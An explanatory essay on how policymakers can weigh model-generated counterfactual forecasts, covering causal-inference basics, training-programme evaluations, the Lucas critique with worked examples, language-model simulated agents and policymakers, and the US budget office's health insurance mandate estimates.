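# How policymakers should weigh model-generated forecasts of counterfactual policy outcomes

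## What a counterfactual policy forecast is and how it can be checked

A counterfactual policy forecast estimates what would happen, or would have happened, under a policy other than the one a government follows. Officials want such estimates before almost any decision, because the case for a policy depends on comparing outcomes with and without it, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. Computer models now produce many of these estimates. Some of these models are decades old, while language models, which are AI systems trained on text, have been used for this since about 2023.

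Suppose a city is deciding whether to fund a job-training programme. Each resident who might enrol has two possible annual earnings figures a few years later, which statisticians write as Y(1) with the training and Y(0) without it. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) traces this notation to Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. If a resident would earn $27,000 with the training and $24,000 without it, the treatment effect for her is Y(1) − Y(0) = $3,000. But once she enrols, nobody can observe her Y(0). The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

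Evaluators therefore work with averages, usually the average effect on the people who took part, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1], where E means an average and D = 1 marks a participant. They can calculate the participants' average Y(1) from pay records, but they have to estimate the average Y(0), the counterfactual outcome, because no record contains it.

To compare effects on different outcomes, researchers often divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of its spread. If earnings among eligible residents have an SD of $15,000, a $3,000 gain is 0.2 SD, the same size as a 20-point gain on a school test with an SD of 100. Because 0.2 SD is more money in a group with very unequal pay than in a group with similar pay, a city treasurer still needs the effect in dollars.

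A forecast should also come with a range, and over many forecasts the ranges can be checked for calibration, which means that they contain the result as often as they are supposed to. Suppose a model gives 80% intervals for the effects of 50 training programmes. About 40 of the intervals should contain the result. If only 27 do, or 54%, the intervals are too narrow. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval should extend 1.28 standard deviations of the forecast error on either side of the estimate, but an interval that contains 54% of results extends only 0.74. The real errors are then about 1.7 times as large as the stated ones, and an official who reads "a gain of $2,000 to $4,000" should think of roughly $1,300 to $4,700. Good coverage alone proves little, because a forecaster can achieve it with ranges too wide to rule anything out.

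### Expecting an outcome and causing it

People often confuse three questions about a policy. A plain forecast answers "What will unemployment in this city be next year?" by averaging over the council's possible decisions. A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), answers "What will it be if the council adopts the programme?" with the probability of outcome Y among cases where policy X is in place, for whatever reason. Answering "What will the programme cause?" requires what the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when somebody sets X from outside, regardless of the circumstances that would normally have led to it.

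The difference matters most when governments act because things are getting worse. Suppose 50 of 100 cities are about to lose a large factory. Without training programmes, unemployment next year will be 10% in those cities and 5% in the others, and a programme lowers it by one point anywhere. Councils that expect a closure are more likely to act, so 40 of the 50 cities losing a factory adopt a programme, compared with 10 of the other 50. Average unemployment is then (40 × 9% + 10 × 4%) ÷ 50 = 8% among the adopters and (10 × 10% + 40 × 5%) ÷ 50 = 6% among the rest. A model that has learned these records perfectly will forecast 8% with a programme and 6% without one, and a reader who treats the gap as the programme's effect will conclude that training raises unemployment by two points. In fact, average unemployment would be 6.5% if all 100 cities adopted programmes and 7.5% if none did.

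The 8% is the correct answer for a national agency that wants to know how many jobless people live in cities with programmes, but it is no use to a mayor deciding whether to start a programme.

The same mistake can make a policy look more effective than it is, because people tend to enter training after a run of bad luck, when their earnings might have recovered anyway. The National Supported Work programme, a US scheme of the mid-1970s, gave temporary jobs to people with very poor prospects. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) reports, in 1982 dollars, that the men's average earnings fell from $2,860 two years before the programme to $1,472 the year before it. Between 1975 and 1978, earnings rose by $2,910 among men in the programme sample and by $2,063 among similar men who had been randomly excluded. The difference of $847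 is the estimated effect of the programme, so a forecast that trainees' earnings would rise by about $2,900 would have been accurate but more than three times as large as that effect.

### Scoring a forecast of something nobody sees

That random draw provides the most direct way to score a counterfactual forecast. In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets a place, so the average earnings of the people left out (the control group) estimate what the participants would have earned without the programme. Evaluators can compare a forecaster's Y(0) with that average, and a forecast effect with the difference in average earnings between the groups. Trial estimates are also uncertain, however. LaLonde's estimate for men was $886 with a standard error of $476, so its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about $1,800. Few programmes have a trial to compare against. *Experimentally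 Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job-training programmes now operating in the United States have been through one.

When nobody has run a trial, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an accident of history or administration partly substitutes for random assignment. Imbens and Xu reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players to see how the size of a prize affects later earnings. Prize size was not purely random among the respondents, since some people buy more tickets or answer more surveys than others. The data included six years of earnings from before the win, which allowed a placebo test that estimates the prize's "effect" on earnings it cannot have changed. An estimate far from zero would be a sign of hidden differences between the groups, but the lottery data passed the test.

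Comparisons depend more on assumptions when chance plays less of a role in who gets the policy. In lecture slides, the economist Raj Chetty compares US public housing projects that won a federal HOPE VI rebuilding grant with projects that did not but had similar incomes and racial composition beforehand. The estimated gain is $25,000 in lifetime earnings for each year a child grows up in a rebuilt unit. This estimate is valid only if the two groups of projects would have stayed similar without the grant. Their earlier similarity supports that assumption but cannot prove it.

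Some questions allow neither kind of check. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* to improve analysts' counterfactual forecasts, which it defines as statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. The programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations where, unlike in history, an experimenter can change one decision and run events forward again. IARPA's summary gives no accuracy figures. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems, using the strategy game Freeciv. A forecaster receives a report on the state of a game and answers questions about its future, and the answers come from continuing the game. Simulations allow exact scoring of questions that can't be resolved in the real world, but they measure skill at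 predicting the simulation. Only real outcomes can show how far that skill carries over to, for example, a labour market.

### Why plausible estimates need the check

LaLonde's study shows what can go wrong without a trial. He had the results of a real experiment. He set its control group aside, put in its place groups of people from ordinary national surveys, and applied the statistical methods that economists of the time used to adjust for differences between trainees and everyone else. If the methods worked, they would recover the trial's answer. These are some of his estimates of the programme's effect on men's annual earnings:

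| Comparison group | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Adjusted for all recorded traits and earlier earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's own control group | $886 | $798 | $662 |
| Male household heads in an income survey | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | −$1,228 |
| Men in that survey who were out of work when interviewed in 1975 or 1976 | $697 | −$509 | $397 |
| Men in a labour-force survey linked to Social Security records | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | −$805 |

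Nobody would have published the −$15,578 estimate, because it compares former addicts, ex-offenders and school dropouts with settled heads of household. The last column is more troubling because it shows the kind of estimate a careful economist might have reported, and the estimates from both large surveys have the wrong sign.

An economist can test a comparison group carefully before relying on it and still get the effect wrong. LaLonde ran such tests for the women in the programme. One survey group's earnings before the programme were within $77 of the trainees', and the estimates based on that group barely changed when he used different statistical methods. The group passed every test available without the trial, but it gave an estimated effect about $2,100 larger than the trial's $851.

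In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the trial result for a subset of the men by comparing trainees only with people who resembled them. Imbens and Xu later ran a range of modern methods on the same data. Once they had trimmed the samples so that trainees and non-trainees overlapped, the methods largely agreed, and with one of the two surveys their estimates also came close to the trial result. But the methods failed the placebo test, because they found large negative "effects" of training on earnings from before the training began. With the other survey, the trimmed estimates were all negative while the matching trial figure was $306, although the samples were too small to rule out chance. So agreement between several methods gives an official little reason to trust them if they all use the same incomplete records, and one match with a trial may be luck.

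### Predicted earnings against 37 trials

Chetty and colleagues studied the problem with far better records and more trials. They assumed some bias and measured how large it usually is, whereas earlier researchers mostly tested whether an estimate was free of bias.

They linked training records to anonymised US tax records covering 327 million adults between 1999 and 2025. Using only people who had not enrolled, they fitted a machine-learning model to predict later earnings from work history, demographics and place of residence. The model then predicted Y(0) for each participant from their records before enrolment. They estimated the effect by subtracting this prediction from participants' actual earnings, with a small statistical correction. They did not use the trials' control groups to build the model, so they could use those groups to test it.

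For Year Up United, which gives disadvantaged young adults classroom training followed by an internship, the method estimated a gain of $10,116 a year, measured two to five years after enrolment, compared with $9,627 in the trial. Across all 37 trials, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.93. The size of the errors matters more, because the correlation would be unchanged if every estimate were $3,000 too high. The typical gap between the predicted Y(0) and the control group's earnings was $2,333 (a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight). Removing the part due to chance variation in the samples leaves a typical bias of $1,717, and a formal test firmly rejects the hypothesis of zero bias.

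Adding back the estimates' own sampling error brings their total typical error to $2,073, compared with $2,126 for the trials. This small advantage depends on the larger number of participants usually available outside trials. With the trials' own participants, their total typical error is $2,257. It is fair to describe the estimates as about as accurate as a typical trial.

The data accounted for much of the accuracy. When Chetty and colleagues repeated LaLonde's type of regression for each of the 37 trials, its typical bias was $4,485. A flexible model with the full population but only his short list of characteristics still had a bias of $3,279, while a simple linear regression with the long list had a bias of $2,698. Errors were far larger without work history, exceeding $10,000 for models that used only demographics or only residence. A city official shown such an estimate could reasonably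 start by asking how many years of past earnings went into it.

The 95% interval extends $4,063 either side of the estimate, so an estimated gain of $6,000 can be distinguished from no gain but not from a gain of $9,000. The 95% figure is derived mathematically by assuming that biases follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is weaker evidence than counting how often the intervals contained the right answer in held-out trials. It also assumes that the new programme's bias comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials. There is some reason to doubt this second assumption, because the estimated bias falls to zero when the welfare-to-work and subsidised-job schemes are excluded. This suggests that the error is mostly in those schemes and that $1,717 is too small a figure for them. The model also overpredicts earnings in the year when adults enrol, because it has no data on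 the job loss that led them to enrol. It also relies on work histories, which school leavers and new immigrants lack.

A trial's result can be inaccurate when an official applies it elsewhere. In one trial of Year Up United, effects across the nine sites had a standard deviation of $7,000. For a site one standard deviation above the average, the trial's pooled estimate would be off by about $7,050, while an estimate made for that site and year would typically be off by $2,073.

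The paper discloses that Raj Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, which uses these methods to invest in training programmes. The Social Finance Institute's *Using Big Data to Understand What Works* describes a partnership to bring the approach to training providers and state governments, and says the estimates are as reliable as those from trials. The 37 comparisons support little more than a claim about average error in similar programmes. The term "digital twin" can also mislead, because Chetty and colleagues use it for a statistical prediction whose error is no larger than a trial's, whereas *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) uses it for a language model that answers questions as a particular person would.

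### Models that supply both outcomes

This method is useful, but the city can only use it after deciding to run the programme, because it predicts Y(0) for people who have already enrolled and whose Y(1) is in the tax files. A council that has not yet started a programme must forecast both outcomes, along with the state of the economy in which the trainees will look for work. Four families of models are designed to make these forecasts.

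A microsimulation applies a policy's rules to records of many households or firms and adds up the results. It suits questions such as who would qualify for a training grant and what the grants would cost. An agent-based model simulates many people who follow behavioural rules and affect one another. It can therefore represent trainees taking jobs that other residents would have had, an effect that Chetty and colleagues assume does not occur. Users can ask a language model for a forecast directly or tell it to answer as a person with given characteristics. In a 2026 test, the economist Eva Vivalt scored such models against the results of trials. Macroeconomic models, the oldest type, use equations estimated from past data to link totals such as unemployment, prices and public spending. The relations in these equations can shift when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour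 in response. Economists call this objection the Lucas critique.

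## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that in nearly a century of British records, wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Samuelson and Solow (1960), in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, discussed a similar relation for prices in the United States and named it the Phillips curve. Many economists came to read the curve as showing that a government could choose lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Magness's *Historical Revision and the alleged “myth” of an exploitable Phillips Curve* quotes Samuelson and Solow's estimate that prices might have to rise by up to 5% a year, "the necessary cost of high employment and production in the years immediately ahead".

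Historians disagree about how much that paper influenced policy. *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve* argues that readers in the 1960s did not take it as a case for inflationary policy, and the paper's phrase "in the years immediately ahead" suggests a short-run estimate. The large forecasting models of the time implied a lasting trade-off. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), traces the trade-off in these models back to 1955. He reports that economists' simulations with the major models uniformly implied that permanently higher inflation would change average unemployment.

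In the 1970s the United States had stagflation, a combination of high inflation and high unemployment. According to Robert Lucas, the fitted Phillips curves roughly predicted the start of the inflation but missed the shift that followed, when any given unemployment rate came with more inflation than before. Lucas's explanation was that people had come to expect the inflation. Jumps in the price of oil also raised both inflation and unemployment, so the decade alone does not show why the curve moved.

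### Fitting the curve at 2% and moving to 6%

Lucas used a model in which people respond only to inflation they did not expect. He wrote it in terms of output, but a version with unemployment is easier to follow. Suppose that, in per cent,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Surprise inflation creates jobs in this model because sellers have incomplete information. Suppose a baker finds that bread sells for 3% more than she expected. If only the price of bread has risen, she should bake more and hire someone. If all prices have risen by 3%, she is no better off. She cannot yet see all prices, so she assumes that part of the rise is specific to bread and expands a little.

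Now suppose that for 20 years inflation has varied between 0% and 4% around an average of 2%, and everybody has expected 2%. Unemployment was 7% in years without inflation, 6% in years with 2% and 5% in years with 4%. An economist who fits a line to these records gets

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation.

The line fits perfectly. If the economist sets aside five of the years as a test, the line predicts those perfectly too. Expected inflation has no term of its own because it never varied, but it is included in the 7, which is 6 + 0.5 × 2.

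The government asks what would happen if it let inflation rise to 6% and kept it there. The line gives 7 − 3 = 4% unemployment. The table compares that forecast with what happens if people's expected inflation moves halfway to actual inflation each year.

| Year of the new policy | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment, forecast | Unemployment, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
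| 2 | 6% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 4% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 4% | 5.75% |
| Eventually | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

The forecast is exactly right in the first year, which is when officials are most likely to check it. After that, unemployment gradually returns to its old rate, while inflation remains three times as high as before. If the government announces the policy and people believe it, they expect 6% inflation from the start and unemployment never falls.

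Keeping unemployment at 4% would require inflation to exceed expectations by four points every year. If people adjust their expectations as gradually as before, inflation would have to be 6%, then 8%, 10%, 12% and so on. Once people expect 6%, a return to 2% inflation raises unemployment to 8% in the first year. By the time expectations are back at 2%, the extra unemployment has exactly offset the earlier reduction.

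The slope of 0.5 can change as well. In Lucas's derivation, a seller attributes a share τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²) of an unexpected price rise to her own market, where τ is the standard deviation of price movements specific to one market and σ is the standard deviation of surprises in the general price level. If τ is 2 points and σ is 1 point, the share is 0.8. If a new policy makes inflation erratic and σ rises to 4 points, the share falls to 0.2, because sellers learn that unexpected price rises mostly reflect the general price level. A four-point surprise then lowers unemployment by half a point instead of two.

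Economists had tried to capture slow adjustment by adding past inflation to the equation, but this did not solve the problem. Suppose 0.6 of any departure of inflation from its average carries over into the next year, and people know this. The fitted equation will then have a coefficient of −0.5 on this year's inflation and +0.3 on last year's. These sum to −0.2, so the economist will conclude that a permanent four-point rise in inflation permanently lowers unemployment by 0.8 points, when the true long-run effect is zero. Lucas therefore dismissed the simulation tests that had found a lasting trade-off, since they would have found one whether or not it existed.

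Lucas's general argument follows the same steps. The equations of a macroeconomic model summarise people's decisions about what to buy, produce and invest. People make those decisions based partly on what they expect, including what they expect of policy, so the equations will change if the government changes how it makes policy. Economists wrote next year's economy as F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is the economy's present state, x is policy, ε is chance and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. They compared policies by changing x and holding θ fixed. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule the government follows in choosing x.

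Ignoring this can make a policy look too weak as well as too strong. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of a tax credit for business investment by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to disappear next year will hurry to buy machines now. Lucas calculated that introducing a frequent but short-lived credit could raise the capital firms want about seven times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's assumption implied. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. Both ratios depend on his simplifying assumption that firms adjust fully within a year, and he thought a more realistic delay would probably reduce them.

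Lucas accepted that the models of his day were good at short-term forecasting, but he denied that this was evidence about the accuracy of their policy simulations. Forecasters re-estimated their equations often, made little use of data from before 1947 and shifted an equation up or down when its recent errors all had the same sign. Those habits keep forecasts accurate while the parameters θ drift, but they don't show how θ would change under a new policy. A finance minister can reasonably use a model's forecasting record to judge its figure for next quarter's tax revenue, but should give that record very little weight when considering whether to triple the inflation target.

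Lucas did think economists could evaluate some policies. If a government follows a stable rule that the public understands, economists can hope to estimate how people respond to it. He could not conceive of a model that would predict responses to unannounced, improvised policies, so he concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

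### Small moves within a familiar regime

One early response was to keep the existing models but let expectations change with the policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* did this in two well-known models of the US economy, simulating different constant rates of money growth. However, Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed the approach of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent to be itself open to the Lucas critique. People who think carefully about the future will expect governments to change their rules from time to time, and a simulation leaves this out if it treats the new rule as permanent and the change as a complete surprise.

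The critique had a large effect on the profession. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, wrote that among academic macroeconomists the usual methods had "not just been attacked, they have been discredited". He later recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that many economists thought they had nothing useful to say about month-to-month monetary policy decisions and should only compare rules. Sims thought this went too far, because most policy changes are small moves within a familiar regime. For example, the public has seen many quarter-point interest rate increases, and the historical data already include its reactions to them.

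The example above supports him on this point. While people expect 2% inflation, the fitted line correctly predicts that a single year at 3% will lower unemployment by half a point. Its predictions go wrong only when the change is large or lasting enough to alter what people expect. The size of a change is a poor guide by itself to whether the line will hold, because a small change that lasts for years can shift expectations more than a large one that the government soon reverses.

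Economists still have to separate the effects of a small policy move from the effects of the circumstances that led to it, as with the cities that adopted training programmes because a factory was closing. In *Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?*, Sims argued that every model used for decisions needs some uncertain assumptions to make this separation. He preferred vector autoregressions, in which each variable depends on the recent past of all the others, because economists can measure how much uncertainty those assumptions add to the results.

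If the critique matters in practice, fitted equations should break down when policy changes. Economists including Neil Ericsson and John Irons in the 1990s and Glenn Rudebusch in the 2000s examined the evidence for this, and such tests often found little instability. That is a good reason not to discard every fitted equation, but it is weaker evidence about large policy changes. Suppose unemployment also varies by about one point a year for unrelated reasons, and an economist has ten years of data from before a policy change and ten from after it. The estimated shift in the line will have a standard error of about 0.45 points. If average inflation moves from 2% to 3%, the true shift is 0.5 points, which the economist could easily miss. A move from 2% to 6% shifts the line by two points, which would be hard to miss. The stability of equations through modest policy changes may therefore mainly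 reflect how small those changes were.

### When past policy surprises are enough

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, the measured effects of past policy surprises are enough to work out what would have happened under a different policy rule, even if the economy's other equations are unknown.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows the method. A central bank's rule is to raise its interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation. An energy shock raises inflation by 2.5 points this year and 1.5 points next year. The aim is to estimate how the economy would have responded if the rule had been to raise the rate by 2.5 points for each extra point of inflation instead. Past data show the effects of an unexpected rate rise this year and of a surprise announcement today that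 the rate will rise next year. The announcement lowers inflation immediately because people act on what they expect.

| Change in percentage points | Interest rate, this year | Interest rate, next year | Inflation, this year | Inflation, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shock under the old rule | +3.75 | +2.25 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Surprise rise this year | +1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Rise announced now for next year | 0 | +1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
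| Sum of the three rows | +4.75 | +3.25 | +1.9 | +1.3 |

In the last row the interest rate is 2.5 times inflation in both years, so the new rule holds this year and people also expect it to hold next year. According to the theorem, this row shows what would have happened under the new rule. An older method, from Sims and Tao Zha, imposes the rule through a new surprise each year, so people in the first year do not know that the bank will also be tougher in the second. This is the error Lucas warned about, and with these numbers it raises the method's estimate of this year's inflation from 1.9 points to 2.17.

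The theorem depends on three assumptions. First, the private economy must be linear, so that doubling a policy surprise doubles its effects and a cut has the opposite effect of a rise, whatever state the economy is in. Second, policy must affect people only through the present and expected future path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate, so that it makes no difference to them whether the path comes from a rule or a departure from it. Third, the old and new rules must each lead to a single stable outcome.

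McKay and Wolf show that many standard models satisfy the assumption about how policy affects people. The assumption fails in models where people try to infer what the government knows from a policy move, and McKay and Wolf cite Lucas's own 1972 work as an example. The baker's case is similar, because her reaction to a price depends on how erratic policy has been. McKay and Wolf also say their method is poorly suited to changes in the inflation target, so it could not have corrected the forecast for the move from 2% to 6%.

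An exact answer also requires knowing the effects of surprises about policy at every future date, and economists have reliable estimates for only a few. McKay and Wolf took two published series of US monetary surprises, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects, and combined them to match each new rule as closely as possible. For a shock to investment, they could closely imitate several rules, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not a fixed interest rate. A central bank can therefore use past surprises to get a useful answer about whether to react more strongly to inflation, provided it checks how closely those surprises can reproduce the new rule.

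### Can simulated people adapt to a new rule?

Some researchers now hope to avoid the problem by simulating people. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, say that agents based on language models are "less susceptible" to the Lucas critique because they can reason about a change in their environment instead of following fixed rules. (All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code for their experiments.) The claim has some merit, because a simulated worker who reads that the central bank now aims for 6% inflation can ask for a larger pay rise at once, whereas the fitted line cannot use the announcement.

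The experiments that Horton and colleagues report do not test this claim directly. In the closest one, 43 language models chose between two applicants for a dishwasher job, with or without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage led the models to choose more experienced applicants, in line with an earlier field experiment on real employers. But adding a sentence to the instructions saying that applicants typically ask for $12 an hour increased the minimum wage's effect on the hired worker's pay from $1.31 to $1.98 an hour.

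In reality, a $15 minimum wage would change what applicants typically ask for. A researcher who writes "$12" into the instructions therefore holds fixed something the policy would change, much as the fitted line held expected inflation at 2%. The agents could account for the change only if someone told them about it or the simulation generated it.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to simulate up to 100 workers, who choose how many hours to work, and a planner, who sets income tax rates. In one version the workers also vote on who should be the planner. Karten and colleagues say this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve along with the economy. But Lucas's question was whether real people would respond to a given tax as the model predicts, and letting simulated workers choose who sets the taxes does not test that.

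The simulated workers adjust their hours after a tax change to raise their score on a formula for the value of income and the burden of work. The researchers supplied the formula, and the workers' instructions include hints, such as that working less had lowered the score. This is close to ordinary economic modelling, where the results depend on whether the formula describes people well. Karten and colleagues compare their tax schedules with others inside the same simulation, but they do not compare the workers' responses with those of human taxpayers.

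A simulation can also combine adaptable agents with equations fitted to past data. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) says that calibrated agent-based models are positioned to address the Lucas critique because they can explore alternative policies. The paper's model of New York City during the Covid-19 pandemic has 8.4 million simulated residents, and a language model determines how likely different types of resident are to work or stay at home after a stimulus payment. An equation then converts willingness to work into an unemployment rate, using coefficients fitted to data from the pandemic. Those coefficients could shift under a different policy, for the reason Lucas gave.

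The more basic difficulty is that the agents' behaviour comes from text people wrote under the policies of their time. Horton and colleagues explain that language models learn about people from social science research and from ordinary writing in which people discuss prices, jobs and bargains. Someone who has lived with 2% inflation for decades may hardly think about it when asking for a raise, and a model trained on such people's writing may learn their inattention as if it were a permanent trait. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes a related limit. The language model in these simulations stays fixed, so the agents do not acquire lasting new strategies.

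An agent may also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Simulated workers asked about a move to 6% inflation may behave as Lucas predicted because their training text includes the history of the 1970s and many textbook accounts of Lucas. Horton and colleagues reply that using established theory is an advantage when the theory is correct. That is reasonable for a policy that resembles past ones, but it helps little with a policy nobody has studied.

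A laboratory experiment could test the claim. Researchers would pay several hundred people to play sellers in a market game, where they see their own price but not the general price level. Prices would rise by about 2% a round until the players' behaviour settled. Each group would then get a new rule, drawn at random from a wide range that includes announced and unannounced inflation of 6%, erratic inflation and falling prices. The researchers would tune the language-model agents using only the rounds under the old rule, give them the same announcements as the human players, and record their choices before the humans played under the new rule. Unfamiliar names for the goods and currency would make it harder for the agents to recognise a textbook problem.

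If the agents' errors were no larger under the new rules than under the old one, the critique would not apply to them in that setting. If the errors grew as the rules moved further from 2%, the agents would have the same weakness as the fitted line, though perhaps a milder form of it. The researchers should also score the fitted line and a simple model with explicit expectations, since agents that cannot beat the simple model add little. In a field version, researchers could randomly offer some households a temporary benefit and others a permanent one after the language model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. A chatbot's accurate forecasts of next month's inflation would not answer the critique, because Lucas did not dispute short-term accuracy.

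Horton and colleagues recommend testing agents on related problems where human data exist, and they accept that no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in a new setting without a correct causal model. Until someone tests simulated citizens across changes in policy rules, officials have no good reason to trust them more than a conventional model when a policy departs sharply from the past.

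### A language model inside a macroeconomic simulator

Another approach models citizens' behaviour with equations and makes the language model the policymaker. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, connected a small language model to six macroeconomic simulators. Most of these are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which describe how an economy changes over time as households and firms respond to chance events. At each turn, the language model reads the state of the simulated economy and a measure of how economic news has changed, then chooses a policy move such as a rise in interest rates. The simulator then calculates the next period. Training rewards the language model for bringing inflation, output and sometimes unemployment closer to their targets.

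The reward depends on simulated results, so a language model can less easily earn it with advice that merely sounds plausible. Dubey and colleagues have not yet reported whether the training works, but their tests with hand-picked policy moves show how much the results depend on the scoring. In a simulated stagflation, a small rise in interest rates slightly improved the score when inflation was weighted heavily, while a larger rise worsened it under standard weights. They stress that any answer is "conditional on equations, calibration, measurement, and the admissible action space", and they plan to report results separately for each simulator so that readers can see where the simulators disagree.

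Suppose the language model is rewarded for low unemployment and not penalized for inflation. If the simulator contains the fitted Phillips curve, unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation, the model will learn to choose 6% inflation over 2%, because that permanently cuts unemployment by two points. If the simulator instead contains the equation with expected inflation, and simulated people believe what the central bank announces, an announced move to 6% will earn no extra reward. The recommendations differ only because the simulators treat expectations differently, so an official would need to examine those equations before giving the model's advice any weight.

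## The US budget office and the health insurance mandate

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that estimates what bills would cost. To forecast how many Americans will have health insurance, it uses a microsimulation, a model that works from household records instead of economy-wide totals. Congress used one of these forecasts to help pay for a tax cut in 2017, although CBO had warned when it published the forecast that the true effects would probably be smaller.

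The forecast concerned the individual mandate, a rule in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 that most people must have health insurance or pay a penalty. *Estimating the Costs of Proposals Affecting Health Insurance Coverage* (Masi, 2018) reports that an uninsured adult living alone owed $695 or 2.5% of income above the tax-filing threshold, whichever was more, up to a cap. The mandate was meant to bring healthy people into the insurance market, because premiums rise when mostly sick people buy insurance. In late 2017 Congress was considering dropping the mandate and wanted to know how many people would then go without insurance.

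### From survey records to a national total

CBO's current model, HISIM2, uses a Census Bureau survey of about 95,000 households, so each household represents more than a thousand others. *Sources and Preparation of Data Used in HISIM2* (Banthin, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how CBO prepares the records. Staff correct answers people often get wrong, add estimates of medical spending and premiums, and group relatives who could share a family plan, since they decide together. They then project the records forward. In 2019, they used 2015 data to simulate the population for every year through 2029.

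The model next applies the law to each record and calculates who qualifies for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and who qualifies for a subsidy in the marketplaces, where people without insurance through a job can buy it.

It then has to predict who will buy. For the 2017 forecast, which came from an earlier version of the model, Masi gives this rule for how much repeal changes the effective price of insurance:

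price shift = (legal penalty × probability of collecting it) + nonfinancial shift.

The nonfinancial shift is a dollar figure for how a mandate affects people beyond the amount of the penalty, through factors such as their habit of obeying the law and their tendency to react more strongly to a penalty than to a subsidy of the same size.

An example with five invented single adults shows how much the result depends on that last term. Their penalties follow the legal formula, and the government collects 80% of the penalties.

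| Record | People it represents | Premium after subsidy | What insurance is worth to them | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner, earns $30,000 | 2,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $556 |
| Driver, earns $30,000 | 1,500 | $2,400 | $2,000 | $556 |
| Designer, earns $50,000 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $3,900 | $793 |
| Writer, earns $60,000 | 800 | $5,000 | $5,300 | $993 |
| Builder, earns $70,000 | 1,200 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $1,193 |

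Each person buys insurance if its value to them, plus the expected penalty and the nonfinancial shift, is at least the premium. With the same records, law and arithmetic, the estimated effect of repeal depends on the size of the shift. If the shift is zero, the penalty changes only the drivers' decision, and repeal adds 1,500 people to the uninsured. If it is $400, the mandate also keeps the designers insured, and repeal adds 2,500. If it is $900, the mandate keeps the builders insured too, and repeal adds 3,700.

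When healthy people leave, insurers have sicker customers on average and raise premiums. A 10% rise would take the writers' premium to $5,500, so another 800 people would drop out. The cleaners would stay, because their subsidy rises along with the premium.

CBO prefers individual records to a spreadsheet that applies an average response to each group. In the example, insurance is worth $2,571 on average to the people earning $30,000, which is more than the premium. A model with one average person in that group would therefore predict that nobody in it drops out, when 1,500 drivers do.

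In HISIM2, by contrast, each household picks the option with the highest score, based on the household's income, its likely medical bills and a constant for each type of insurance (Hong and Hopkins, 2026, *The role of nonfinancial factors in the Congressional Budget Office's health insurance projections*). If only money mattered, almost everyone eligible for free Medicaid would enrol, but many don't. CBO therefore sets the constants so that the model's totals match actual enrolment. When there are no data yet, it adjusts them using published research.

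Most of the uncertainty comes from this behavioural step. Before the Affordable Care Act, CBO had little evidence except from Massachusetts's own health insurance mandate and from rules about car insurance and driving licences. The Commonwealth Fund's *The Effect of Eliminating the Individual Mandate Penalty* (2018) gives results from a RAND Corporation model under several assumptions about behaviour. Depending on the assumptions, the number of people losing insurance ranged from 2.8 million to 13 million, and the effect on the federal deficit ranged from a reduction of $8 billion to an increase of $3.6 billion.

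### Thirteen million, then eight and a half

CBO's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* (2017) estimated that repeal would increase the number of uninsured people under 65 by 4 million in 2019, 12 million in 2021 and 13 million in 2027. The effect grew over time because CBO expected people and employers to react gradually. Deficits would fall by $338 billion over ten years, mainly because the government would subsidise insurance for fewer people. CBO expected very similar results if Congress kept the mandate and removed only the penalty, which Congress did the month after the report was published.

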